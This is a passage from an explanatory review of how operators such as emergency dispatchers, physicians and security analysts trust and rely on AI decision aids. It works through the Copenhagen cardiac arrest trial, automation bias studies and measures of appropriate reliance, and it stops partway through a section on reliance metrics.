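# Trust, transparency and accountability in AI decision support for operators, and how such systems are tested in live use

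## What operational decision support is, and the problem of trusting it

An operational decision support system is software that advises a person who must decide and act on events as they happen. Air traffic controllers use these systems to spot aircraft on converging paths, hospital nurses to pick out patients who are getting worse, and security analysts to find the few real intrusions among thousands of warnings. The operator is the person who receives the advice, makes the final decision and acts on it. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system into use, such as a hospital or an ambulance service, and it has often bought the software from a separate developer.

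The software's advice is sometimes wrong, and the operator may have only seconds or minutes to judge whether it is. Following every suggestion passes the software's mistakes on to the patient or the aircraft, while ignoring them all loses the benefit of even accurate advice. Emergency dispatch is a convenient example because few steps separate the software from the patient, and researchers in Copenhagen have described one dispatch aid in detail.

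### One emergency call, from data to outcome

When someone in Copenhagen calls 112 about a person who has collapsed, the police answer and transfer the call to a medical dispatcher, who is a nurse or a paramedic. The dispatcher has to judge from the caller's description whether the patient's heart has stopped. If it has, the caller should begin chest compressions at once, with the dispatcher giving instructions over the phone. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* reports that up to 25% of out-of-hospital cardiac arrests go unrecognised in the first call. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested software meant to help dispatchers recognise more of them.

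A speech model turns the audio of a call into text and a classifier analyses that text, so transcription mistakes carry through to every later step. These mistakes are more likely for some callers than for others. In Seattle, where the fire department has used AI on live medical calls since 2023, a 2019 memo had warned that the technology could introduce bias based on accents, disabilities and race, according to EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026). Some calls may also go unanalysed. Blomberg and colleagues ran their model on servers too small for the load, and over 16 months it processed only 169,049 of 226,130 calls, about three quarters. Under the rules of their trial, a dispatcher who saw no alert did not know whether the model was running. The lack of an alert could mean that the call was probably not a cardiac arrest or that the model had not analysed it, and a sensible dispatcher would treat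 these cases very differently.

Next comes the prediction. For each second of conversation the model computed the probability of a cardiac arrest from everything in the call up to that point, and once the figure passed a preset threshold the call counted as a suspected arrest. Any threshold lets through some false alarms and holds back some real cases, and moving it trades one error for the other. Because arrests are rare, the false alarms pile up quickly. Of the calls the model processed, 1,110 (0.7%) were arrests that the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry later confirmed. The model's sensitivity, meaning the share of real arrests it flagged, was 85.0%, which makes about 944 flagged and 166 missed. Its specificity, the share of all other calls it correctly left alone, was 97.4%. That sounds excellent, but the remaining 2.6% of nearly 168,000 calls comes to roughly 4,370 false alerts. The chance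 that any one alert was right is therefore

944 / (944 + 4,370) ≈ 17.8%

or fewer than one in five. The dispatchers' own suspicions were right 55.8% of the time, although they caught a smaller share of the arrests (77.5%).

The display is the only part of the system that the dispatcher sees. In Copenhagen, it was a conspicuous warning on the main screen that did not otherwise interrupt the work. A display can fail if it is easy to overlook, appears after the dispatcher has reached a conclusion, or leaves out information the dispatcher needs to weigh the warning. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* uses the Copenhagen tool as its example of an aid without explanations, because it alerted dispatchers to a suspected cardiac arrest without showing the reasons.

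The dispatcher then has to judge the call from the alert, the caller's voice, the answer to the question about breathing, and experience from years of earlier calls. The dispatcher may dismiss a correct alert, perhaps because the last four were false, or may accept a wrong one. A less noticeable error is to stop probing because no alert has appeared. The last two errors are usually attributed to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without enough checking or to miss what the aid did not flag.

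A correct judgement helps the patient only if people can act on it. Dispatchers who heeded an alert had instructions to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately. *Strengthening the WHO Emergency Care Systems Framework* describes the Copenhagen centre as one where medical dispatchers assess the urgency and technical dispatchers handle the logistics of sending vehicles. Helping the patient may still be impossible if no ambulance is free or the caller cannot get to the patient. In about one in ten of the arrests that Blomberg and colleagues analysed, the caller was not with the patient.

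The outcome comes last, and it depends on much besides the aid. *Cardiac Arrest* notes that a missed arrest delays treatment and a false alarm wastes scarce resources. The waste can be smaller than the number of false alerts suggests, since many of those callers need an ambulance anyway. Blomberg and colleagues estimated that if dispatchers had always followed the model, the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens would have risen by 2.7%. The outcome is also known too late to help with the current call. The researchers needed a national register to learn which alerts had been right, and dispatchers have no such record during a call.

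Good performance at one step does not guarantee an effect at later steps. The Copenhagen model detected more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did, but in a randomised trial, dispatchers who saw its alerts did not recognise significantly more arrests than those who did not.

### Advice, automatic action and the forms advice takes

The Copenhagen software showed the dispatcher a warning, which the dispatcher could ignore, but it could not send an ambulance. With automatic action, the software carries out the step itself, and a person can at most stop it. The boundary between advice and automatic action is less firm in practice. A deployer can forbid its staff to override the advice, or leave them too little time to do so, and the operator then merely relays the software's output. In *Ironies of Automation*, the British psychologist Bainbridge (1983) saw no sense in using a person only to pass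 on instructions, since the computer could just as well drive a more reliable device.

Advice also comes in several forms, which operators have to handle differently. An alert, like the cardiac arrest warning, marks a condition that probably exists now. The operator has to confirm or dismiss it, and remember that the absence of an alert is also weak evidence. A ranking orders cases that compete for the same resource. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of AI in emergency call-taking, including one that ranked less urgent patients by risk for times when resources ran short. A ranking shows only relative risk, so the top patient may be fairly well on a quiet night, and the tenth may be in danger on a bad one.

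Another study in the same review forecast how long an ambulance would take to arrive, to support the dispatch of drones that carry defibrillators. The operator still has to decide how to act on a forecast. A recommended action removes that step, which makes it more convenient and harder to check. For example, the Seattle program has been prompting dispatchers to route some lower-level medical calls to a nurse line, according to KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026). Any such prompt depends on a judgement about how bad it is to send a seriously ill caller to a nurse, compared with sending an ambulance to someone who does not need one. Whoever built or configured the software made that judgement, and the dispatcher sees only the resulting prompt.

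The newest form is a second opinion from a large language model, written as free text about the case and often including reasons. Those reasons can help an operator find a mistake, but a wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one. There is little evidence from dispatch so far. Lee and colleagues found two studies that used a language model as the main system. One simulated conversations between dispatchers and callers, and the other measured how far a model agreed with experts on a set of scenarios. Neither study showed a dispatcher the model's opinion during a real call.

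### Trust, reliance, transparency and accountability

People use the words trust, reliance, transparency and accountability loosely, and much confusion about decision aids comes from treating one as a sign of another. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the field's standard definition of trust, which is the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what the operator does with the advice. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about the aid shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the aid, and the operator acts on that intention only as far as circumstances allow. Transparency is information about what the aid is doing, why, how sure it is and where it fails. Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and attach consequences.

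The dispatcher can have any of these without the rest. A dispatcher who thinks highly of the software but has two people shouting down the line may never look at the alert, and so trusts the software without relying on it. Lee and See describe the general case, in which operators trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to engage it. Reliance without trust is just as possible. If a supervisor reviews every alert that staff ignore, dispatchers who consider the software useless may still send an ambulance each time to avoid having to explain themselves. A researcher who looked only at the logs would record heavy reliance and might mistake it for trust.

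Transparency can lower trust, and sometimes it should. A dispatcher might reasonably become more sceptical if the screen showed that fewer than one alert in five turns out to be a cardiac arrest. Transparency also does not make anyone accountable. A centre could display a full explanation for every alert and never review how calls were handled. Accountability can also exist without transparency, since a dispatcher may have to justify to an inquiry why they ignored an alert that came with no reasons.

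*Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the city's fire department had run software from the Danish company Corti on all emergency medical calls since December 2023 without public disclosure, city council review or evaluation under the city's surveillance ordinance. Dispatchers saw the software's prompts, but callers did not know it existed. A deployer can therefore be transparent with operators without being transparent with the people affected, or the reverse. Accountability came late, as the council raised questions only in 2026. *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (The Daily Chronicle, 2026) recounts that a technology officer inside the city government had warned the department years earlier.

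None of the four is good in itself. Trust should be calibrated, meaning that it matches how reliable the aid is in the conditions at hand. Reliance is appropriate when the operator follows right advice and rejects wrong advice. Over-reliance (following wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting right advice) both do damage. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene after the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefits.

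However, a simple count of right and wrong responses can mislead. With the Copenhagen figures, a dispatcher who dismissed every alert would be correct more than four times in five, but would also dismiss the alerts for real cardiac arrests. Overlooking one of those is far worse than sending an unnecessary ambulance.

### Where the problem was first described

Concern about this is older than machine learning. Bainbridge wrote about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She argued that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the person an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody knew how to automate. The operator must also monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. Vigilance studies had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source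 where very little happens. Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Operators also tend to have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than average. Her "final irony" was that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training people.

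A dispatcher with an alert on the screen is better placed than Bainbridge's plant operator, because the dispatcher still handles every call and stays in practice. But Bainbridge also had doubts about computer advice. Operators who follow it react more slowly and in a less integrated way than those who work out the sequence of actions themselves, and they get no practice in thinking. She also cited a study in which operators performed worse with computer aid, because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

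*The ironies of human factors* (2025) takes her argument further. It argues that the discipline still tends to treat variation in how people work as a liability to eliminate or control, even though few of its remedies would work without that variation. Applied to dispatch, this is a reason not to count every departure from the software's advice as an error.

In 1997 Parasuraman, of the Catholic University of America, and Riley, of the manufacturer Honeywell, defined four terms that most later work builds on. Use is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead to failures of monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, commonly caused by false alarms. These often arise because designers set the balance between false alarms and misses without considering how rare the condition is. The Copenhagen arithmetic is an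 example of this problem from two decades later. Abuse is the automation of functions by designers and managers without enough regard for how it affects human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the automation. Abuse matters when assigning blame, because an operator's misuse or disuse may have begun with a decision by the developer or the deployer.

These questions have become more pressing as decision aids spread. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported from a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals that 42% of American 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. That figure combines centres that use AI daily with those still evaluating it. Research has not kept pace. Of the 18 studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed, 11 developed a model on past data, and none of those 11 tested its model on independent data from elsewhere. Only two of the 18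 were randomised trials, and they showed no consistent improvement.

A deployer deciding whether to give its staff such an aid therefore needs to know when operators rely on an aid appropriately, what information and duties help them do so, and what kind of test could show that they do. The choice of test limits what the deployer can learn about the other two questions. Recorded calls can show how often a model is right, but not how a dispatcher will respond to an alert during a live call, when they must decide whether to send an ambulance, so reliance can be fully tested only when operators act on the advice in real work.

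## How operators' trust forms, changes and goes wrong

A dispatcher starting with a new aid has little to judge it by except a training session, colleagues' opinions and the first few alerts. Experience changes that first view, and two people who use the same aid can end up with opposite opinions of it. In their 2004 review, Lee and See tried to reconcile such findings from ships, cockpits, process plants and laboratory simulations, and their account is still the usual starting point.

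### What trust rests on

Lee and See sort the information that trust is based on into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the aid does and has done. A dispatcher who remembers that several recent alerts were correct is judging performance. Process is how the aid works and whether its method suits the situation. A dispatcher who knows that the software analyses a transcript of the call has reason to doubt it when the line crackles, even if it has not yet made a mistake. Purpose is why the developer built the aid, and whether the deployer uses it as the developer intended. Software designed to detect cardiac arrest in adults deserves no particular confidence when the caller describes a choking infant.

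Operators' trust in a new aid often starts from its stated purpose, because they can read a description of the aid before it has a track record. Lee and See cite an experiment in which operators began with a high level of trust solely because they had read what the automation was for. Trust tends to be stable when it rests on several kinds of knowledge about an aid, but fragile when it rests on only one. If a nurse trusts a deterioration score only because it did well for a month, a single missed patient may destroy that trust. A colleague who also knows that the score depends on vital signs entered every few hours can work out why it missed the patient and when it will probably miss another.

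Besides reasoning this way, operators judge an aid by its category and reputation, and they react emotionally when it does something unexpected. In Lee and See's account, feelings influence the reasoning more than the reverse. Reputation can also mislead. False alarms usually make people slower to respond to warnings, but in one experiment in the review, gossip that overstated the alarm's dependability offset this effect.

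### How well trust fits the aid

An operator's trust can match an aid's ability on average and still be too high or too low in every individual case. Lee and See therefore separate calibration from resolution and specificity.

Calibration concerns the overall level of trust. About 18% of the Copenhagen alerts were correct, so a dispatcher who assumed that half were real would trust them too much, and one who assumed one in fifty would trust them too little. Resolution is how much trust changes when the aid's ability changes. If an aid's warnings are right 90% of the time for adults and 50% of the time for children, a nurse who sees equal numbers of both and always assumes 70% will be right on average, but will trust every warning about an adult too little and every warning about a child too much.

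Trust can be specific to parts of a system or to moments in time. With high functional specificity, an operator trusts some parts more than others, and might accept the software's transcript of an address while doubting its diagnosis. People seem able to make such distinctions. In experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. With high temporal specificity, trust follows moment-to-moment changes in the aid. This is harder when operators cannot see the changes, as the Copenhagen dispatchers could not when the overloaded servers skipped a call.

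### A model of how experience changes trust

Most studies measure trust once, with a questionnaire at the end, and so miss how it got there. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, treat it as a quantity that changes after every task. Their model uses a Beta distribution, a probability curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. Roughly, α is the accumulated evidence that the aid works and β is the evidence that it does not. Predicted trust is the mean of the curve:

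trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed weight to α, and each failure adds a different fixed weight to β. The starting values and the two weights vary from person to person, and the researchers estimate them from trust ratings.

To see how the model behaves, take an invented operator who starts with α = 8 and β = 2, which gives a trust of 0.80. This operator gives a success a weight of 1 and a failure a weight of 4. A single failure raises β to 6:

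8 / (8 + 6) = 8/14 ≈ 0.57

It then takes sixteen successes to get back to where the operator began:

(8 + 16) / (24 + 6) = 24/30 = 0.80

The heavier weight on failure explains only part of this. If both weights were 1, a failure would still lower trust from 0.80 to 8/11, or about 0.73, and recovery would still take four successes. An operator at 0.80 already expects the aid to be right, so another success adds little information. Finding that trust falls further after an error than it rises after a success therefore does not by itself show that operators overreact.

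The weights have a more lasting effect on where trust ends up. If an aid is right a fraction *r* of the time, trust settles after many tasks at

*r* × (success weight) / [*r* × (success weight) + (1 − *r*) × (failure weight)]

With equal weights this comes to *r*, which is perfect calibration. With weights of 1 and 4 and an aid that is right 90% of the time, it comes to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4), or about 0.69, and no amount of further experience closes the gap. (An operator may have good reason to be this wary if the aid's errors are costly.)

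Guo and Yang fitted the model to data from 39 participants who steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images with the help of an imperfect detector. Participants rated their trust in the detector after each of 100 trials. The estimated weight for failures was generally larger than the weight for successes. The model's typical prediction error was 0.072 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models. That result used a new rating from the participant every ten trials. With a rating only every 25 trials, the error rose to 0.085.

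Other work supports the asymmetry. Lee and See report that trust tends to follow an automated system's worst behaviour. But a simple count of successes and failures does not explain every finding. Four of the 39 drone participants reported almost no trust throughout, whatever the detector did, and some others' trust fluctuated in ways the model did not predict. The kind of failure also matters. In studies of process control, a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large but constant one, presumably because operators could learn to work around the constant fault. Some researchers have found that trust drops sharply once reliability falls below a certain level, although their estimates range from 60% to 90%.

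A bigger difficulty is how the Beta model treats the order of events. An early failure causes a larger immediate drop in trust than a late one, but the final level depends only on the number of successes and failures. Ten failures followed by ninety successes produce the same final trust as ninety successes followed by ten failures. For real operators, the order seems to have a lasting effect. Lee and See report that people who first met an unreliable aid continued to trust and use it less after it had improved. A likely reason is that people who distrust an aid stop using it, so they no longer see it succeed. Small initial differences can therefore grow until one operator relies on the aid completely and another never uses it. The model also assumes that operators learn at once whether the aid was right, but dispatchers seldom do.

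### Alerts, silence and the arithmetic of false alarms

A single figure for trust is also too crude for an aid that raises alerts, because operators respond both to alerts and to their absence. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, calls the first response compliance and the second reliance. A hospital nurse complies by going to the bedside when the alarm sounds, and relies, in Meyer's narrower sense, by leaving more time between rounds because the alarm has stayed quiet. Compliance ought to depend on how often alerts are true, and reliance on how often silence means that nothing is wrong.

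The two can be very far apart. Suppose that 1 case in 100 is real, and that an aid flags 90% of the real cases and, wrongly, 5% of the others. In 10,000 cases this gives:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real case | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not a real case | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alerts are true, or about 15%, while the aid's silence is wrong in just 10 of 9,415 cases, or about 0.1%. The developer can correctly advertise the aid as right 95% of the time (9,495 cases of 10,000), but an operator who notices only the alerts will find it wrong 11 times out of 13. If the alerts are independent of one another, the chance that a given ten consecutive alerts are all false is (11/13)¹⁰, or about 19%. After such a run, an operator may decide that the software is broken when it is working as specified.

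Ignoring an alert can therefore be reasonable. Answering every alert means 5.5 wasted responses for each real case, which is worthwhile only if the benefit of catching that case outweighs the burden of those wasted responses. It easily does for cardiac arrest, but may not for a minor security warning that takes an analyst half an hour to investigate.

Operators also know things that the aid does not. In this example, an alert multiplies the odds of a real case by 18 (90% divided by 5%), raising the chance from 1 in 100 to about 15%. If a dispatcher has already heard enough to put the chance at 1 in 1,000, the same alert raises it only to just under 2%. This calculation assumes that the dispatcher's information is separate from what the software has analysed, and on an emergency call the two overlap. Even so, a dispatcher who dismisses that alert may have weighed it correctly.

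The habit of dismissing alerts can spread to cases where it is dangerous. False alarms can also affect what operators do when the aid gives no alert. In laboratory experiments, they have tended to weaken both compliance with alerts and the willingness to relax when there are none, whereas missed cases mainly weaken the willingness to relax. Operators who get many false alarms may therefore keep double-checking the quiet cases, where the aid in the example is almost always right.

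AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when an AI model rarely errs, and so miss the few errors it makes. Most of the experimental evidence comes from aviation tasks. Lee and See report that people detected almost all automation failures when monitoring was their only task, but fewer when they also had other tasks and the automation was highly reliable. Researchers found the same result with experienced pilots and with rarer faults. In a simulated flight, giving participants back one monitoring task for ten minutes substantially improved their detection of later failures.

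### Physicians and planted errors

An operator can read a language model's written opinion and look for mistakes, which might make it seem less dangerous than a silent alarm. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether physicians with some training would find such mistakes. The 44 participants, all doctors registered in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious cases using conventional references and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. A randomly chosen half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases.

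The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), describes how physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, their final choice and sensible next steps. The reviewers who marked the answers did not know which group each physician was in. Physicians scored 84.9% on average with unaltered advice and 73.3% when the advice contained planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points overall (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) and 18.3 points on the final diagnosis alone.

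These averages cover all six cases. If the harm fell entirely on the three with planted errors, it came to roughly 28 points in each. Consulting the advice was optional, and about 70% of the participants in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician. Since everyone had taken the 20-hour course, the trial cannot show whether the training helped, only that it did not fully protect physicians from the planted errors, at least in an exercise with written cases and no real patient.

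Because both of the trial's groups received advice from ChatGPT, the trial cannot separate automation bias from the effect of wrong information in general. A physician who reads a confident but mistaken note from a senior colleague may do just as badly, and nobody would call that automation bias. Separating the two would require another group that received identical wrong recommendations under the name of a human expert. If that group lost as many points, the problem would be bad advice in general, but if it lost fewer, the difference would be due to the advice coming from a machine. A group with no advice would also show whether a flawed aid is worse than none.

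*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), an earlier experiment with a similar design, gave physicians human-written advice on X-rays and labelled some of it as the work of an AI. Wrong advice significantly reduced accuracy whether or not it carried the AI label, which favours the objection. The label may still have some influence. In a follow-up that used only correct advice, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians were more accurate when they thought the advice came from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) calls the question unsettled and cites work in which people punished machines more heavily than human experts for the same error rates.

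The harm to a hospital is the same under either explanation, but the remedy depends on which is right. Warning staff about computers would do little against a general weakness for confident advice, whereas asking them to record their own opinion first might help in both cases. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes work by Xu, who found that even physicians deferred more to a model's recommendation when they saw it before forming their own judgement.

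There is better evidence that wrong advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations pushed diagnostic accuracy below the unaided level. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared physicians' answers before and after they saw a model's advice. When physicians had been right and the model was wrong, they kept the right answer in 64.6% of cases and abandoned it in the rest.

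Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced radiologists. The opening run of correct suggestions makes these figures hard to apply to ordinary practice, but a successful demonstration might similarly win staff's trust before they encounter the aid's mistakes.

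*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, which tested a remedy for automation bias. The researchers gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases and ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The researchers produced each rating by averaging those of three language models from different families. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

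This is encouraging, though the interval includes a very small benefit. The trial also tested both cues together, so its results don't separate their effects. Besides prompting physicians to pay attention, the traffic light gave them the combined opinion of three more models, so they could have scored better by following it without thinking. They would then have only moved their reliance from one aid to another, and would still go wrong whenever all the models made the same mistake. A fairer test of attention would show an equally conspicuous warning on randomly chosen cases.

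### Other operators, and recovery after a visible error

Security analysts face the same problem but must decide faster. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) had participants sort a stream of alerts in a simulated security centre with help from an AI tool that was sometimes misleading. Some participants came to accept its recommendations with little scrutiny, decided faster and described their decisions as obvious. Others kept checking and overriding the recommendations, even after the tool improved. The researchers attribute this difference largely to early experience, because participants who saw a run of correct recommendations began to accept them almost automatically, while those who saw an early error remained suspicious.

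That fits the reports of lasting damage from a bad start better than it fits the Beta model, but the evidence is weak. Not all the participants were professional analysts. Malamas and Koutras also write that everyone received the same alerts in the same order, so it is hard to see how only some could have met early errors. Differences between the participants may explain much of the split.

Operators differ in self-confidence, and they tend to rely on automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. In a driving study that Lee and See cite, errors by a navigation aid reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among those in an unfamiliar one. Similarly, in medicine, the scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that experts and more self-confident users were less likely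 to follow incorrect AI advice.

Whether trust recovers after an error depends on the error's cause. Lee and See distinguish acute failures, such as a fault that maintenance staff repair, from chronic ones, such as a software bug that remains. After an acute failure, trust falls and then gradually returns. With a chronic failure, trust keeps falling until operators understand the fault and learn to allow for it, after which they may use the faulty aid sensibly. Trust takes time to fall and to recover, so an operator may still rely on an aid that has started to fail, or avoid one that engineers have already fixed.

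For trust to recover, the operator also has to see the aid working. People cannot observe an automatic pump controller while they are running the pump by hand, and Lee and See suggest this is one reason trust in such controllers did not fully return after the controllers improved. An aid that only gives advice is easier to observe, because its alerts still appear on the screen when the operator ignores them. But the operator has to find out which alerts were right. A radiologist might learn this from a biopsy result, while the dispatcher in Copenhagen would have needed the national register.

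Feedback about an aid's limitations and the kinds of errors it makes can help users avoid both over-reliance and disuse, according to earlier work cited by Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*. Their own experiment suggests that people may not trust an aid more after seeing it succeed. In a simulation of course planning, 157 participants received advice from a human adviser, who in some versions made a mistake that an AI assistant then corrected. The mistake lowered trust in the adviser, but the correction did not raise trust in the AI. The participants' role was closer to a patient's than an operator's, so the result may not carry over to people who work with an aid every day.

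Few researchers have tracked what operators do after an aid fails. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a synthesis of studies from high-risk settings, found that most of the studies treated trust as an attitude, and that when reported trust fell, reliance did not consistently change to match. An analyst might rate the software poorly after it makes a bad mistake but still accept its next fifty recommendations because a long queue leaves no time to check them.

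## How appropriate reliance is measured

An ambulance service that wants to know how its dispatchers rely on a decision aid will usually look at trust questionnaires, how often staff accept the advice, or how accurate their final decisions are. These measures are all easy to collect, but any of them can mislead when used alone.

### Why ratings, agreement and accuracy mislead

Questionnaire answers only loosely predict behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they relied more on an AI system followed its recommendations more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour (0.425 squared). Ratings also do not show whether people follow the right recommendations. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) found that participants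 who trusted an aid more were more likely to accept both advice that corrected their mistakes and advice that misled them.

Agreement rates describe behaviour, but they have a different flaw. In an invented set of 200 calls, each needing a yes-or-no decision, the dispatcher would be right in 140 without the aid, and the aid is right in 160.

| | Aid right | Aid wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher right alone | 120 | 20 | 140 |
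| Dispatcher wrong alone | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

With only two possible answers, the dispatcher and the aid agree when both are right or both are wrong, and disagree in the other 60 calls. Suppose the dispatcher switches to the aid's answer in 30 of the 40 calls where only the aid is right, and keeps their own answer in 8 of the 20 where only the dispatcher is right. Suppose also that the dispatcher never changes an answer that the aid agrees with.

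The final decisions then match the advice in 182 calls, or 91%. In 140 of those calls the dispatcher would have made the same decision without the aid, so the match rate alone is not evidence of either healthy trust or blind obedience. The same problem remains when only the calls with right advice are counted. The dispatcher followed right advice in 150 of 160 calls (94%), but would have made the same decision anyway in 120 of them.

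Accuracy is better at showing that something is wrong, but it doesn't show the cause. The dispatcher and the aid together get 120 + 30 + 8 = 158 calls right, or 79%. That is better than the dispatcher alone (70%), slightly worse than the aid alone (80%), and well below the 90% they would reach if the dispatcher picked the right side in every disagreement. A dispatcher who switched in 38 of the 40 calls and never held out would also score 158, as would one who switched in only 18 but always held out when right. The first dispatcher should question the aid more, while the second should be more willing to follow it.

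### Two conditional measures

Schemmer and colleagues deal with this by recording what the person would have decided without the aid. Participants judge a case alone, see the advice, and then judge the case again. The researchers set aside the cases where the first judgement matched the advice and calculate two rates from the rest:

relative AI reliance = (times the person switched to right advice) / (cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right)

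relative self-reliance = (times the person kept a right judgement) / (cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong)

For the dispatcher in the example, these are 30/40 = 75% and 8/20 = 40%. The second figure means that the dispatcher usually gives way when the aid is wrong and the dispatcher is right. This weakness was not visible in the 91% agreement or the 79% accuracy.

The same counts show why the pair does worse than the aid alone. Compared with always following the aid, the dispatcher gains 8 calls by resisting wrong advice and loses 10 by dismissing right advice, so the pair gets 160 + 8 − 10 = 158 calls right. To beat the aid without accepting right advice more often, this dispatcher would have to resist wrong advice in at least 11 of the 20 calls.

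Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 199 people recruited online, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. About half saw only the aid's answer, and the others also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it. The highlighting raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.05), while relative self-reliance hardly changed (71.9% without highlighting and 69.5% with it). The average trust rating was 4.45 out of 7 without highlighting and 4.40 with it, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have detected the change in behaviour. The percentages mean little for operators because people do barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews, and the researchers picked reviews so that the aid, normally 86% accurate, was wrong on half of them.

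A study should report both rates because a change to the aid can raise one and lower the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples made people more likely to switch to right advice and less likely to hold out against wrong advice. A combined score can hide this trade-off. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%). If an aid is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more often will raise a combined score, even if they are no better at spotting its errors.

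Leaving out cases where the dispatcher and the aid initially agree can also miss a harmful effect of the aid. In 20 of the 200 calls both are wrong, and the aid's agreement may stop a doubtful dispatcher from asking another question. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and only two used a broader scheme that also classifies what happens when the person and the aid initially agree.

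### Relying at the wrong rate, or on the wrong cases

In the example, the dispatcher scores below the aid, which suggests that they should rely on it more. But of the 22 errors that better choices would have avoided, 12 came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they should rely on it less. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the same contradiction appears in published experiments. They resolve it by separating how often a person follows the aid from how well the person chooses when to follow it.

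They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the aid. Here it is 42 of 60, or 70%, made up of the 30 good switches and the 12 bad ones. They then compare the person's score with three others:

- The baseline is the better of always following the aid and never following it. In the example this is 160.
- The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and picks the better answer in each disagreement. If that information always reveals who is right, the score is 180, and the ideal decision-maker follows the aid in 40 of the 60 disagreements. The gap of 20 between benchmark and baseline is the most that combining the two could add.
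- The constrained benchmark is the best score available to someone who must follow the aid exactly as often as the real person did. Following it 42 times means accepting all 40 pieces of right advice and 2 of the wrong ones, for a score of 178.

The distance from the benchmark then splits into two parts, each measured against the gap of 20:

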